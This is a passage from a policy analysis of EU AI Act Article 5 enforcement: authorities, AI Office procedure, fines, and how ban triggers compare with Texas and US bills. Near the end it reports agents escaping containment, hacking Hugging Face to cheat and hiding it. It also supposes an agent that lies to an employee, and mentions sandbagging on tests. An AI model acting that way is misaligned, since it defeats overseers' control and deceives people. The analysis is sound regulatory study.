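3. The other authorities and the Commission have 30 days to object. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified, and every member state must take action against the system.
4. If one of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified, within 60 days of the notification.

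For most other breaches of the Act, the last two periods are three months and six months. So one active authority could get a prohibited product off the whole EU market about two months after its first order, if nobody objects. It can do much less about how people use AI in other member states. Lithuania's authority can stop the firm from selling the score in Belgium, but it has no power to inspect a Belgian employer that uses software built in-house to read workers' emotions.

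### How many countries have appointed authorities

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule in appointing their authorities a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. The Act requires each state to appoint a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify AI systems. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted nine of the 27 states that had appointed both and twelve that had partly done so. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither.

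| Country | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Denmark | Law in force since August 2025, with three market surveillance authorities |
| Italy | Law in force since October 2025; the National Cybersecurity Agency supervises |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies share the work; a National AI Office due by August |
| Spain | A dedicated agency since 2023, but a wider law still in draft |
| Germany | A government bill names the Bundesnetzagentur; parliament had not yet passed it |
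| Netherlands | A draft law would divide the work among ten authorities |

This count slightly understates how ready countries were to enforce the bans, because notifying authorities play no part in enforcing Article 5. Spain, for example, counted as only partly ready, mainly because it had not settled who would be its notifying authority.

Some governments have probably finished since. Poland's lower house passed its law on 11 June. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) found bills to appoint authorities and set penalties in about half of the 21 member states it surveyed. On 1 September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) listed 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, but this figure doesn't show how many countries are ready. The list also treats Belgium as having chosen a single main regulator,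 although in June that choice rested only on a coalition agreement.

An appointed authority may not be independent. Hungary made its Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority. The Act requires authorities to be impartial, which would be hard for a minister deciding whether the government's own police have used facial recognition illegally.

The bans bind companies and public bodies even in a country that has not appointed an authority. An EU regulation applies directly, so a worker or tenant could in principle ask a national court to enforce Article 5, but they would have to pay for the case themselves and would have no inspector to gather evidence. The Commission can also take a member state to court for failing to appoint an authority.

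### What the AI Office took over

The Digital Omnibus moved some of the most important cases to Brussels. Under the amended Article 75, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises two groups of systems:

- systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model;
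- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that are one themselves.

The first group has exceptions, mostly for areas that already have specialised supervisors. The exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and banks provide.

The AI Office has power over the providers of these systems, but over deployers only if they belong to the same company or group as the provider. National authorities supervise all other deployers.

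| Suspected breach | Who investigates |
|---|---|
| A chatbot manipulates its users, and its developer also built the underlying model | AI Office |
| A companion app does the same, using a model from an unrelated company | National authority |
| A very large social network offers an image tool without adequate safeguards against fake nudes | AI Office |
| An advertising agency uses that tool to make fake nudes | National authority |
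| An EU agency reads its employees' emotions | European Data Protection Supervisor |

This division makes sense because a national regulator would struggle to examine a model that hundreds of millions of people use, and 27 regulators might reach different conclusions about it. But the division can split one scandal into several cases. With the image tool, the AI Office would investigate the platform, one or more national authorities would investigate businesses that misused the tool, and the police would deal with private individuals.

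A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to act. The request must name the company, describe the facts and give well-founded reasons. The office must say within four months whether it intends to act and, if not, why. That is a long time if a nudification tool is being used on new victims every day, but the office can also act on a complaint or on its own initiative.

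### How an AI Office case works

The AI Office can request information and order a company to provide access to a system, explain how it works and keep relevant data. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge may check whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the investigation is necessary.

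Before the office finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let it see the file, except for confidential and internal documents. If the office then decides against the company, it can order changes, impose a fine or take the system off the market. It must publish the decision and name the company. The company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice. The office has five years to act, counted from the end of the breach if it was continuing.

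A case can also end without a finding. If the company offers commitments that would bring it into compliance with the Act, the office can make them binding and close the case. This could get a harmful product fixed sooner than years of litigation would. It is also a rather mild outcome for a practice lawmakers considered unacceptable, since the company may pay no fine and the public may never learn whether it broke the law. The office can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information.

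The Commission has drafted more detailed rules for these proceedings, covering access to the file and time limits. Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš broadly support them in the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), dated 19 November, but want better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. That seems sensible, because an engineer who reports that a chatbot's designers knew it was manipulating users may be easy to identify from the documents, even if the AI Office removes her name.

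Another set of procedural rules has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover general-purpose models, not AI systems, so they do not fill the gap for cases under Article 5.

The AI Office may not have enough people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 staff. Other staff may handle Article 5 cases, so this figure is only a rough guide to the office's capacity for them. The amended Act provides for "adequate resources" for the office, but subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

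Regulators also divide their attention between banned practices and the safety of the most capable models. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

### How large a fine can be

A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that this maximum applies to the two new bans. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two amounts applies.

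| Company | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine under Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small enterprise | €20 million | €1.4 million | €1.4 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| Large company | €500 million | €35 million | €35 million |
| Large company | €2 billion | €140 million | €140 million |
| Very large company | €100 billion | €7 billion | €7 billion |

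The small mid-cap in the second row, which has just outgrown the definition of a medium-sized enterprise, is in the worst position relative to its size. The Omnibus capped fines for such companies at the lower of the two limits for less serious breaches, but not for breaches of Article 5. If this company fails to label AI-generated content, where the limits are €15 million and 3% of yearly turnover, it can be fined at most €3 million. If it breaches a ban, it can be fined up to €35 million, more than a third of its yearly turnover. This sudden jump is hard to justify, even though lawmakers may have wanted to keep the bans strict, because medium-sized companies get the lower limit for the same breaches.

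These are maximums, and authorities must weigh factors such as the gravity of the breach, its duration and whether the company intended it.

The new provision on AI Office fines may be ambiguous. It applies the Act's general penalty rules, including the 7% maximum for banned practices, but also puts "any applicable provision" of the Act under the 3% maximum. A company might argue that the lower maximum now covers Article 5 too. That argument should fail because it would make the reference to the 7% rule pointless, and nothing in the Omnibus suggests that lawmakers wanted to treat the largest providers more leniently than everyone else.

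The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover to make it obey an order or submit to an inspection. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so each day of refusal could cost it up to €5 million.

Public bodies may be exempt from fines, because Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine its own. Several bans mainly concern public bodies such as police forces and welfare agencies. If these bodies cannot be fined, the main sanction would be an order to stop using the system.

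### The first Danish inspections

Denmark prepared early for supervising the bans. On 26 February 2025, less than four weeks after they began to apply, its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, introduced a bill for this purpose. Olsen's *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (2025) presents the bill, which named three authorities. The resulting law took effect that August.

*Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* sets out how Danish authorities divide supervision of the bans. Its publisher, the agency for digital government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), supervises the bans on manipulation, exploitation, social scoring, face scraping and emotion recognition. The data protection authority (Datatilsynet) supervises the bans on crime prediction and biometric sorting, and the courts' administrative agency has a smaller role.

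In September 2026 Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, in telemarketing and other sectors. The announcement came less than two months after the Act's general enforcement rules began to apply, but the agency may have started the inspections before then because the Danish law was already a year old.

Telemarketing is a sensible place to look, since several of the agency's bans could apply there. A sales company might analyse its agents' voices to find out who sounds bored, which point (f) forbids. It might also use AI to pick out older people who are easily confused and sell them expensive contracts, which could breach point (b) if the losses were significant. These examples are hypothetical, not findings about any Danish company, and a completed inspection does not mean that the agency found a breach.

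In early August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. This probably refers to the transparency rules that had just begun to apply, because the 2025 law already covered the bans. If so, a Dane could complain about an employer that used AI to read her emotions, but not about a chatbot that failed to tell her it was AI.

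### How other laws filled the gap

Data protection authorities were dealing with some of these practices well before the AI Act applied, as in the Budapest Bank and Clearview AI cases. On 1 March 2023 Denmark's Datatilsynet began investigating whether the insurer IDA Forsikring could lawfully use AI to analyse recorded customer calls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Datatilsynet Investigation into IDA Forsikring regarding use of AI*. The AI Act's later ban on emotion recognition would not protect those customers, so data protection law covers more here.

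The weakness of data protection law is that it mainly binds whoever processes personal data. A vendor that sells emotion recognition software for employers to run on their own computers may process none, so a regulator would have to pursue the employers one by one. Article 5 of the EU AI Act lets an authority act against a vendor that supplies the software for the banned purpose.

Consumer protection law can deal with misleading AI systems whose effects are too minor for the ban on manipulation. In January 2026 Italy's competition watchdog closed an investigation into the Chinese AI system DeepSeek after the company agreed to warn users more clearly that its answers might be inaccurate (PYMNTS, *Italy Closes Antitrust Probe Into DeepSeek After AI Disclosure Commitments*, 2026). The watchdog obtained this change without the proof of distorted decisions and significant harm that Article 5(1)(a)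 requires, though a clearer warning does not make the answers more accurate.

The Digital Services Act let the Commission investigate X over Grok's sexualised images almost a year before the new bans applied. The two laws will now overlap. For AI built into a very large platform, recital 32 of the European Union's amending law makes the platform's own risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point. The AI Office can still investigate a breach of Article 5 afterwards.

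The recital lets authorities use information from an investigation under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A company under suspicion has little reason to agree, so the AI Office may have to request the same documents again. Authorities must also take into account earlier fines for the same conduct, so that a company does not pay twice for one offence.

None of the fines compensates victims. AI Office fines go into the EU budget, so a woman whose face appears in a fake nude still has to seek damages under national law. Recital 16 confirms that the new bans don't affect her existing claims, including those based on privacy, dignity and the right to her own image.

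## Whether categorical bans suit fast-changing AI

Data protection, consumer and platform law dealt with several of these practices before anyone enforced Article 5, so it is fair to ask why lawmakers should ban any use of AI outright. The case for bans rests on three premises:

1. Some uses of AI wrong people, whatever benefits they bring.
2. Lawmakers can describe those uses in advance.
3. Weighing each case separately would fail to stop them.

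Critics reply that AI's capabilities change faster than statutes, that fixed wording bans harmless uses and leaves out harmful ones, and that vague wording deters lawful work.

### The case for bans

The European Commission relies on the first premise in its yearly review, which describes the banned practices as violating fundamental rights "by their inherent nature". The premise is easiest to accept for fake nudes, because few people would want an authority to weigh a man's enjoyment of the picture against the humiliation of the colleague it depicts.

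The exceptions in Article 5 are hard to reconcile with the premise that these practices wrong people whatever the benefits. An employer may read workers' emotions for safety reasons, and police may scan a crowd for a kidnapped child. Lawmakers evidently weighed the benefits, but only once, for whole classes of cases. That leaves the weaker premise that the benefits usually claimed for these practices, such as a more productive workforce, do not justify them. This premise still supports a ban with narrow exceptions.

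The case for banning harmful uses of AI doesn't support banning AI for what it is able to do. When two members of the US Congress proposed to ban superintelligence, the think tank ITIF objected in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. A similar argument would carry little weight in defence of a nudifier, but it is a serious objection here because a powerful system does not wrong anyone merely by existing. Supporters of such a ban need to argue instead that the danger is too great to accept.

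Lawmakers have had mixed success at describing harmful uses in advance. The eight bans they wrote between 2021 and 2024 missed nudifiers, which they added only after a scandal. But their ban on social scoring, which drew on a popular image of China, also fits a landlord who rejects tenants because of their late-night food deliveries. Lawmakers seem to be better at describing wrongs they have already seen or vividly imagined than at predicting new ones. An incomplete list of bans can still be useful if nobody assumes it covers every harmful use.

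The evidence that case-by-case weighing would fail is weaker than supporters of bans suggest. Hungary's data protection authority did not need a ban to stop Budapest Bank from analysing emotions in calls. Clearview's unpaid fines do not prove that ordinary law is too weak, because a fine for breaching Article 5 would be no easier to collect.

A better argument for the third premise is that companies have more information than the people their systems affect. In a case-by-case assessment, the company knows how its system works and can produce studies of its benefits, while the worker or tenant may not know that the system exists. A ban makes most of those studies irrelevant. It also lets a company's lawyer stop a project before it starts, which may be the ban's largest effect and the hardest to measure.

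Wörsdörfer describes a related idea from ordoliberalism, a German school of economic thought, that the state should set general rules for everyone and avoid intervening in particular cases, where interest groups can seek favours. This is an argument for bans, though lobbyists can influence a rule while lawmakers are writing it, as they did with Article 5.

### The case against bans

AI is changing quickly. The research organisation GovAI notes in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The eight original bans took almost four years to go from proposal to application.

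Technical change makes a ban outdated only if it affects something the ban depends on. Article 5(1)(f) forbids employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, and this applies to a system from 2026 as well as one from 2021. Technical change matters more when it gives companies another way to do the same thing, such as inferring emotions from text instead of voices.

Fixed wording produces bad results in edge cases. Under the Commission's reading, a doctor-supervised tool that detects burnout may be unlawful at work, while a camera that picks out headscarves falls outside the ban on biometric sorting. Vague wording may instead lead a cautious company to abandon a lawful product that it cannot confidently classify. There is little evidence of how often this happens, beyond MorphCast's temporary withdrawal from the EU and one journalist's report about unnamed vendors.

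The complaints that bans are too rigid and too vague also call for opposite remedies. If a figure in euros replaced "significant harm", companies would know the limit, but the ban would allow harm just below it. A critic can fairly call one ban too rigid and another too vague, but it makes less sense to demand that the same ban be both more precise and more flexible.

### How categorical Article 5 really is

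Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the main difference is timing, because lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or regulator decides much of what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write but less to follow and enforce, so it is a better choice when many people face the same situation.

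Whether a precise rule costs less overall than a standard depends on how long it stays useful and how many companies apply it. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the rule costs €10 million more to write but saves €2,000 in legal advice and investigation each time a company applies it. If 1,000 companies apply it each year, it pays for itself after five years. If new technology makes it useless after three, the standard would have been cheaper. With 10,000 companies a year, the rule pays for itself in six months, so the pace of change hardly matters.

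Kaplow also warned against assuming that rules are always crude. People often compare a simple rule with a complicated standard, but a rule can have many conditions and exceptions too. The ban on live facial recognition, with its 16 listed crimes, is one such rule.

The ten bans in Article 5 vary a great deal, though people call them all categorical. The table orders them roughly from those closest to standards to those closest to rules.

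| Ban | What lawmakers settled in advance | What an authority still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and exploitation | The types of technique and the protected groups | Whether the system distorted a decision and the harm is significant |
| Social scoring | That both companies and public bodies are covered | Whether contexts are unrelated, or treatment is unjustified or disproportionate |
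| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, for makers of general tools | The prohibited material | Whether safeguards are reasonable and adequate |
| Crime prediction | That profiling alone is not enough | Whether other facts contributed substantially |
| Live facial recognition | The place, the user and the permitted purposes | Whether a particular search is necessary |
| Face scraping | The source and the kind of database | Whether the scraping was targeted |
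| Emotion recognition | The two settings | Whether a medical or safety reason is genuine |
| Biometric sorting | A closed list of traits | Whether the system infers one of them |

The bans on manipulation and social scoring are better described as standards with very large fines. They give authorities the flexibility that critics of categorical bans want, but lose much of a ban's appeal because a company can argue about proportionality and harm in every case. The bans on biometric sorting and emotion recognition are much closer to what people usually mean by a ban.

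Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein's *Catalogs* (2015) describes an alternative to rules and standards, in which a law lists specific items and adds a general category for similar ones, which courts can fill in. Article 5 has no such category. If it did, an authority might have acted against nudifiers in January 2026 without waiting for a new law. But a company could then face a fine of 7% of its turnover for a practice no lawmaker had named, and the extra speed does not seem to justify that.

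Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that technology would turn a general goal into precise instructions for each situation. So far the prediction looks doubtful for Article 5. The software Lawniczak and Benzmüller built to reason about the social scoring ban still needs a person to decide whether two contexts are unrelated.

### Five things that can trigger a ban

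Bans also differ in what makes conduct unlawful, and this largely determines how quickly a ban becomes outdated and how hard it is to enforce.

| Trigger | Example | How it ages | How easy it is to avoid | How hard it is to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Texas's AI law | Well | Very easy for a company with another motive | Hard |
| Effect | EU ban on manipulation | Well | Fairly hard, unless each person's harm stays small | Hard |
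| Setting | EU ban on emotion recognition | Well, as long as the settings remain distinct | Fairly easy if a different kind of data works as well | Fairly easy |
| Missing safeguards | EU bans of 2026 | Well, but providers must keep improving | Fairly hard for a company that runs its own system | Moderate, because inspectors can run tests |
| Capability | US superintelligence bill | Badly | Depends on how good the tests are | Easy for some abilities, hard for others |

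### Intent: the Texas law

Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in June 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. Months before the signing, its sponsor had abandoned a bill modelled on Colorado's law against discrimination by high-risk systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025). Fellow Republicans had found the Colorado approach too restrictive. The Texas law omits Colorado's duty of care and mandatory impact assessments and ties violations to intentional acts instead, according to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*.

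As enacted, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) forbids developing or deploying AI in a manner that "intentionally aims" to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime. It also bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group, is not enough on its own to prove that intent. The law's ban on social scoring resembles the EU's but binds only government bodies.

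The case of the widower and his companion app is strong under the EU ban but would be much weaker in Texas, where the provider must have aimed at self-harm. The provider could say that it wanted longer conversations and that nobody at the company wanted him to hurt himself. Ignoring complaints about similar cases was reckless, but it doesn't show that the provider aimed at self-harm.

Some of the Texas bans require a "sole intent", which makes them even easier to avoid. For example, a company may not develop or distribute AI with the sole intent of producing unlawful sexual deepfakes. The developer of a nudifier that also removes tourists from holiday photographs could claim a second purpose. A court might reject that claim if hardly anyone used the second function, but the ban would not cover a general image generator with poor filters, because it genuinely has other purposes.

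The enforcement rules make intent harder to prove. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the bans in court. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand documents, but those the law lists are mostly "high-level" descriptions of the system. The company then has 60 days to fix the problem and avoid a lawsuit. The penalty for a violation that cannot be fixed is $80,000 to $200,000. A company is not liable if someone else misuses its system, and it has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing.

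That defence is a good idea because it gives companies a reason to look for problems. The Texas approach also offers certainty, because a developer that intends no harm has little to fear. Under a heading about circumventing "informed decision-making", the bill as introduced also banned AI that intentionally used deceptive trade practices, but the Legislature left that ban out of the new chapter.

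### Effect, setting and missing safeguards

The EU ban on manipulation covers any sufficiently harmful distortion of people's decisions, whatever the technique, so it still applies as new techniques are invented. Defining the ban by harm also makes it hard to enforce, because an authority has to trace each step from the technique to the harm. Good intentions are no defence, but a company can escape the ban by causing only slight harm to each of many people.

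The ban on emotion recognition is much easier to enforce, because an inspector needs to know only where the system runs and what it infers. But the setting can become harder to identify. If an employee uses the same AI assistant to write reports and to talk about her divorce, it is not obvious whether the assistant is inferring her mood in the workplace.

The two bans of 2026 can adapt to new technology because they judge safeguards against the state of the art. An inspector can test an image generator with a thousand requests, without having to find a victim or read the company's emails. The bans are weaker where they rely on the phrase "significant technical modification", which they don't define. Retraining an image model once took some skill. If an AI coding agent can do it in ten minutes on a user's instructions, a court would have to decide whether the modification is still significant.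 Its decision could make more open models unlawful even if neither the models nor the law had changed.

### Capability: the US superintelligence bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. The senator's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The full text was released later that month, and the Associated Press covered its unveiling on 23 September in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

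*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The other is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

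The bill also bans systems that have not reached that level. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

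Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that already exists, and the sponsors' own press release supports the objection. It said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The evaluation group METR had also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research. Whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research is debatable, but a system that automates research meets the definition anyway.

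Supporters could fairly reply that the bill is meant to stop the leading companies, so covering what those companies do isn't a drafting mistake. But that doesn't explain why the ban also covers possession. A small security firm that keeps a downloaded model to test its clients' computers might be committing a crime, since Reason reports that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations.

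A capability trigger would cover more and more over time, because ordinary products keep acquiring abilities that once seemed extraordinary. Most outdated rules cover too little. The trigger's great advantage is that an authority can act before anyone gets hurt. Testers can check fairly directly whether a model can break into a computer, but "greatly accelerate" is much harder to measure. Developers may also be tempted to train a model to do badly on the tests.

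Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also considers this closed loop a more practical target for regulation than superintelligence, computing power or levels of harm. He doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, and expects people to keep doing the parts of research that are hard to specify as tasks. He argues that those people can keep AI under control as long as nobody removes them from the process.

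This would ban a way of working rather than a level of ability, so better models would not automatically breach it. But a lab could assign an employee to approve every step without reading anything. Lawmakers would therefore need to define meaningful supervision. The existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

### An international treaty and Brazil's bill

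The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but doesn't list any bans itself. A government can therefore comply by considering a ban on emotion recognition and deciding against it. This flexibility was probably necessary to get countries with very different laws to sign, but it leaves people with only the protection their own government chooses to give them.

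Brazil's AI bill, PL 2.338/2023, is closer to the EU model. The Senate's version bans a list of uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that Congress had put off the vote until after that year's elections. On 1 October the bill was still in the lower house, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

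### Testing the triggers on AI agents

AI agents can choose their own tools as they pursue a goal over many steps. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this doesn't fit the AI Act's tacit assumptions that people can define a system's limits when they deploy it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is clear.

Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce staff turnover by a tenth, but nobody there tells it how. Over six weeks the agent reads internal messages, builds a tool that detects unhappiness in recorded video calls, and uses it to find employees who may leave. It then writes to one of them, who has heavy debts, and falsely tells her that the firm offering her a better job is about to collapse. She turns the job down.

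- *Intent.* The Texas bans would not apply. The company wanted to keep its staff, and the agent did not encourage anyone to commit self-harm or a crime.
- *Effect.* The EU ban on manipulation might apply, because the lie was deceptive and changed her decision. The authority would still have to show that losing the better job was a significant harm, and would need a record of what the agent did.
- *Setting.* The ban on emotion recognition applies most clearly. The company used AI to infer emotions from its workers' faces and voices, and the ban does not depend on who had the idea. The lack of intent should reduce the fine.
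- *Missing safeguards.* The EU bans of 2026 cover only sexual material. A similar rule for agents would ask whether the provider should have foreseen this behaviour and blocked it, which seems the right question here.
- *Capability.* The US bill would apply only if the agent happened to have one of the six traits. Lying to an employee does not take superintelligence.

The example also shows why checks before release are not enough. The agent built the emotion detector after the company bought the agent, and the company may have become the detector's provider without knowing it.

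A real incident produces almost the opposite result. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. The agents tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

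The Texas law bans AI that aims to encourage a person to commit a crime, but these agents did the hacking themselves. Bans limited to schools or to emotion monitoring at work do not cover this setting. The EU ban on manipulation probably does not apply either. An authority could argue that the agents deceived supervisors who would otherwise have stopped them, but it would also have to deal with the Act's exclusion for testing before release. Only the capability trigger clearly applies, because the US bill lists hacking ability as a precursor. It would have applied before the attack, but also to similar models that never attacked anyone.

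No single trigger for a ban works well for both harm to the people an AI agent deals with and the danger of agents escaping control. Bans based on setting or effect suit the first, but the second calls for rules about what developers build and how they contain it.

### Alternatives to a fixed list

*Licensing* requires approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress, including the MONITOR Act, which would introduce licences for advanced models. Licensing could work for a handful of large developers whose models an authority can test one by one. It would do little to stop an employer from using a small, ordinary model to read its staff's emotions. A licence also applies to the model, while Article 5 mostly prohibits particular uses.

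The SAFE AI Act, another of the three, combines government safety standards with evaluators inside AI companies. It would let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, so the agency could in effect ban fully automated AI research without Congress having to define superintelligence. The bill would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim calls "a very, very long wait". In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups also ask for binding standards and independent audits of advanced AI (ARI, 2026).

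*High-risk duties* suit systems whose main fault is making mistakes. Better data and human review can make a hiring tool fairer, but they cannot make a fake nude acceptable, and if they make an emotion reader more accurate, they also make it more intrusive. The duties may also suit AI agents poorly. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act's rules on human oversight fit badly with systems meant to run largely without people, and that agents are not necessarily high-risk.

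*Moratoria* stop an activity while lawmakers decide what to do. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safety legislation. This is easy to enforce because large data centres are hard to hide. It is also blunt, since it would block new computing capacity for medical research along with everything else. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause that keeps the moratorium in place until a new law "expressly terminates" it, so it would become permanent if Congress never agreed on that law.

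In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be needed, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements, but developers in other countries could continue their work until those agreements exist.

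*Expiry dates* end a ban unless lawmakers renew it. They would suit a ban based on facts that may change, such as a capability threshold or doubts about whether a technology works. They would be a poor fit for a ban on child abuse material, which will remain unacceptable. Each renewal would also give companies another chance to lobby, and some might keep a banned product ready in case the ban was not renewed.

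A list of bans that a regulator can amend would be quicker to update. The Commission can already change the list of high-risk uses this way, but extending that power to the bans in Article 5 would raise a constitutional problem. The EU treaties let lawmakers delegate only "non-essential" changes to a law, and a new ban is probably an essential change. The power would also face a democratic objection, because officials could forbid a whole practice without a vote.

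Lawmakers might avoid most of these problems by letting the Commission suspend a new practice for up to a year if it causes serious harm and no existing ban covers it. The suspension would then end unless Parliament and the Council wrote it into law. Lawmakers would still have to draft the permanent ban carefully. But if the Commission had had this power in January 2026, it could have suspended the supply of nudifiers within weeks, while lawmakers worked on the wording that took effect in December.
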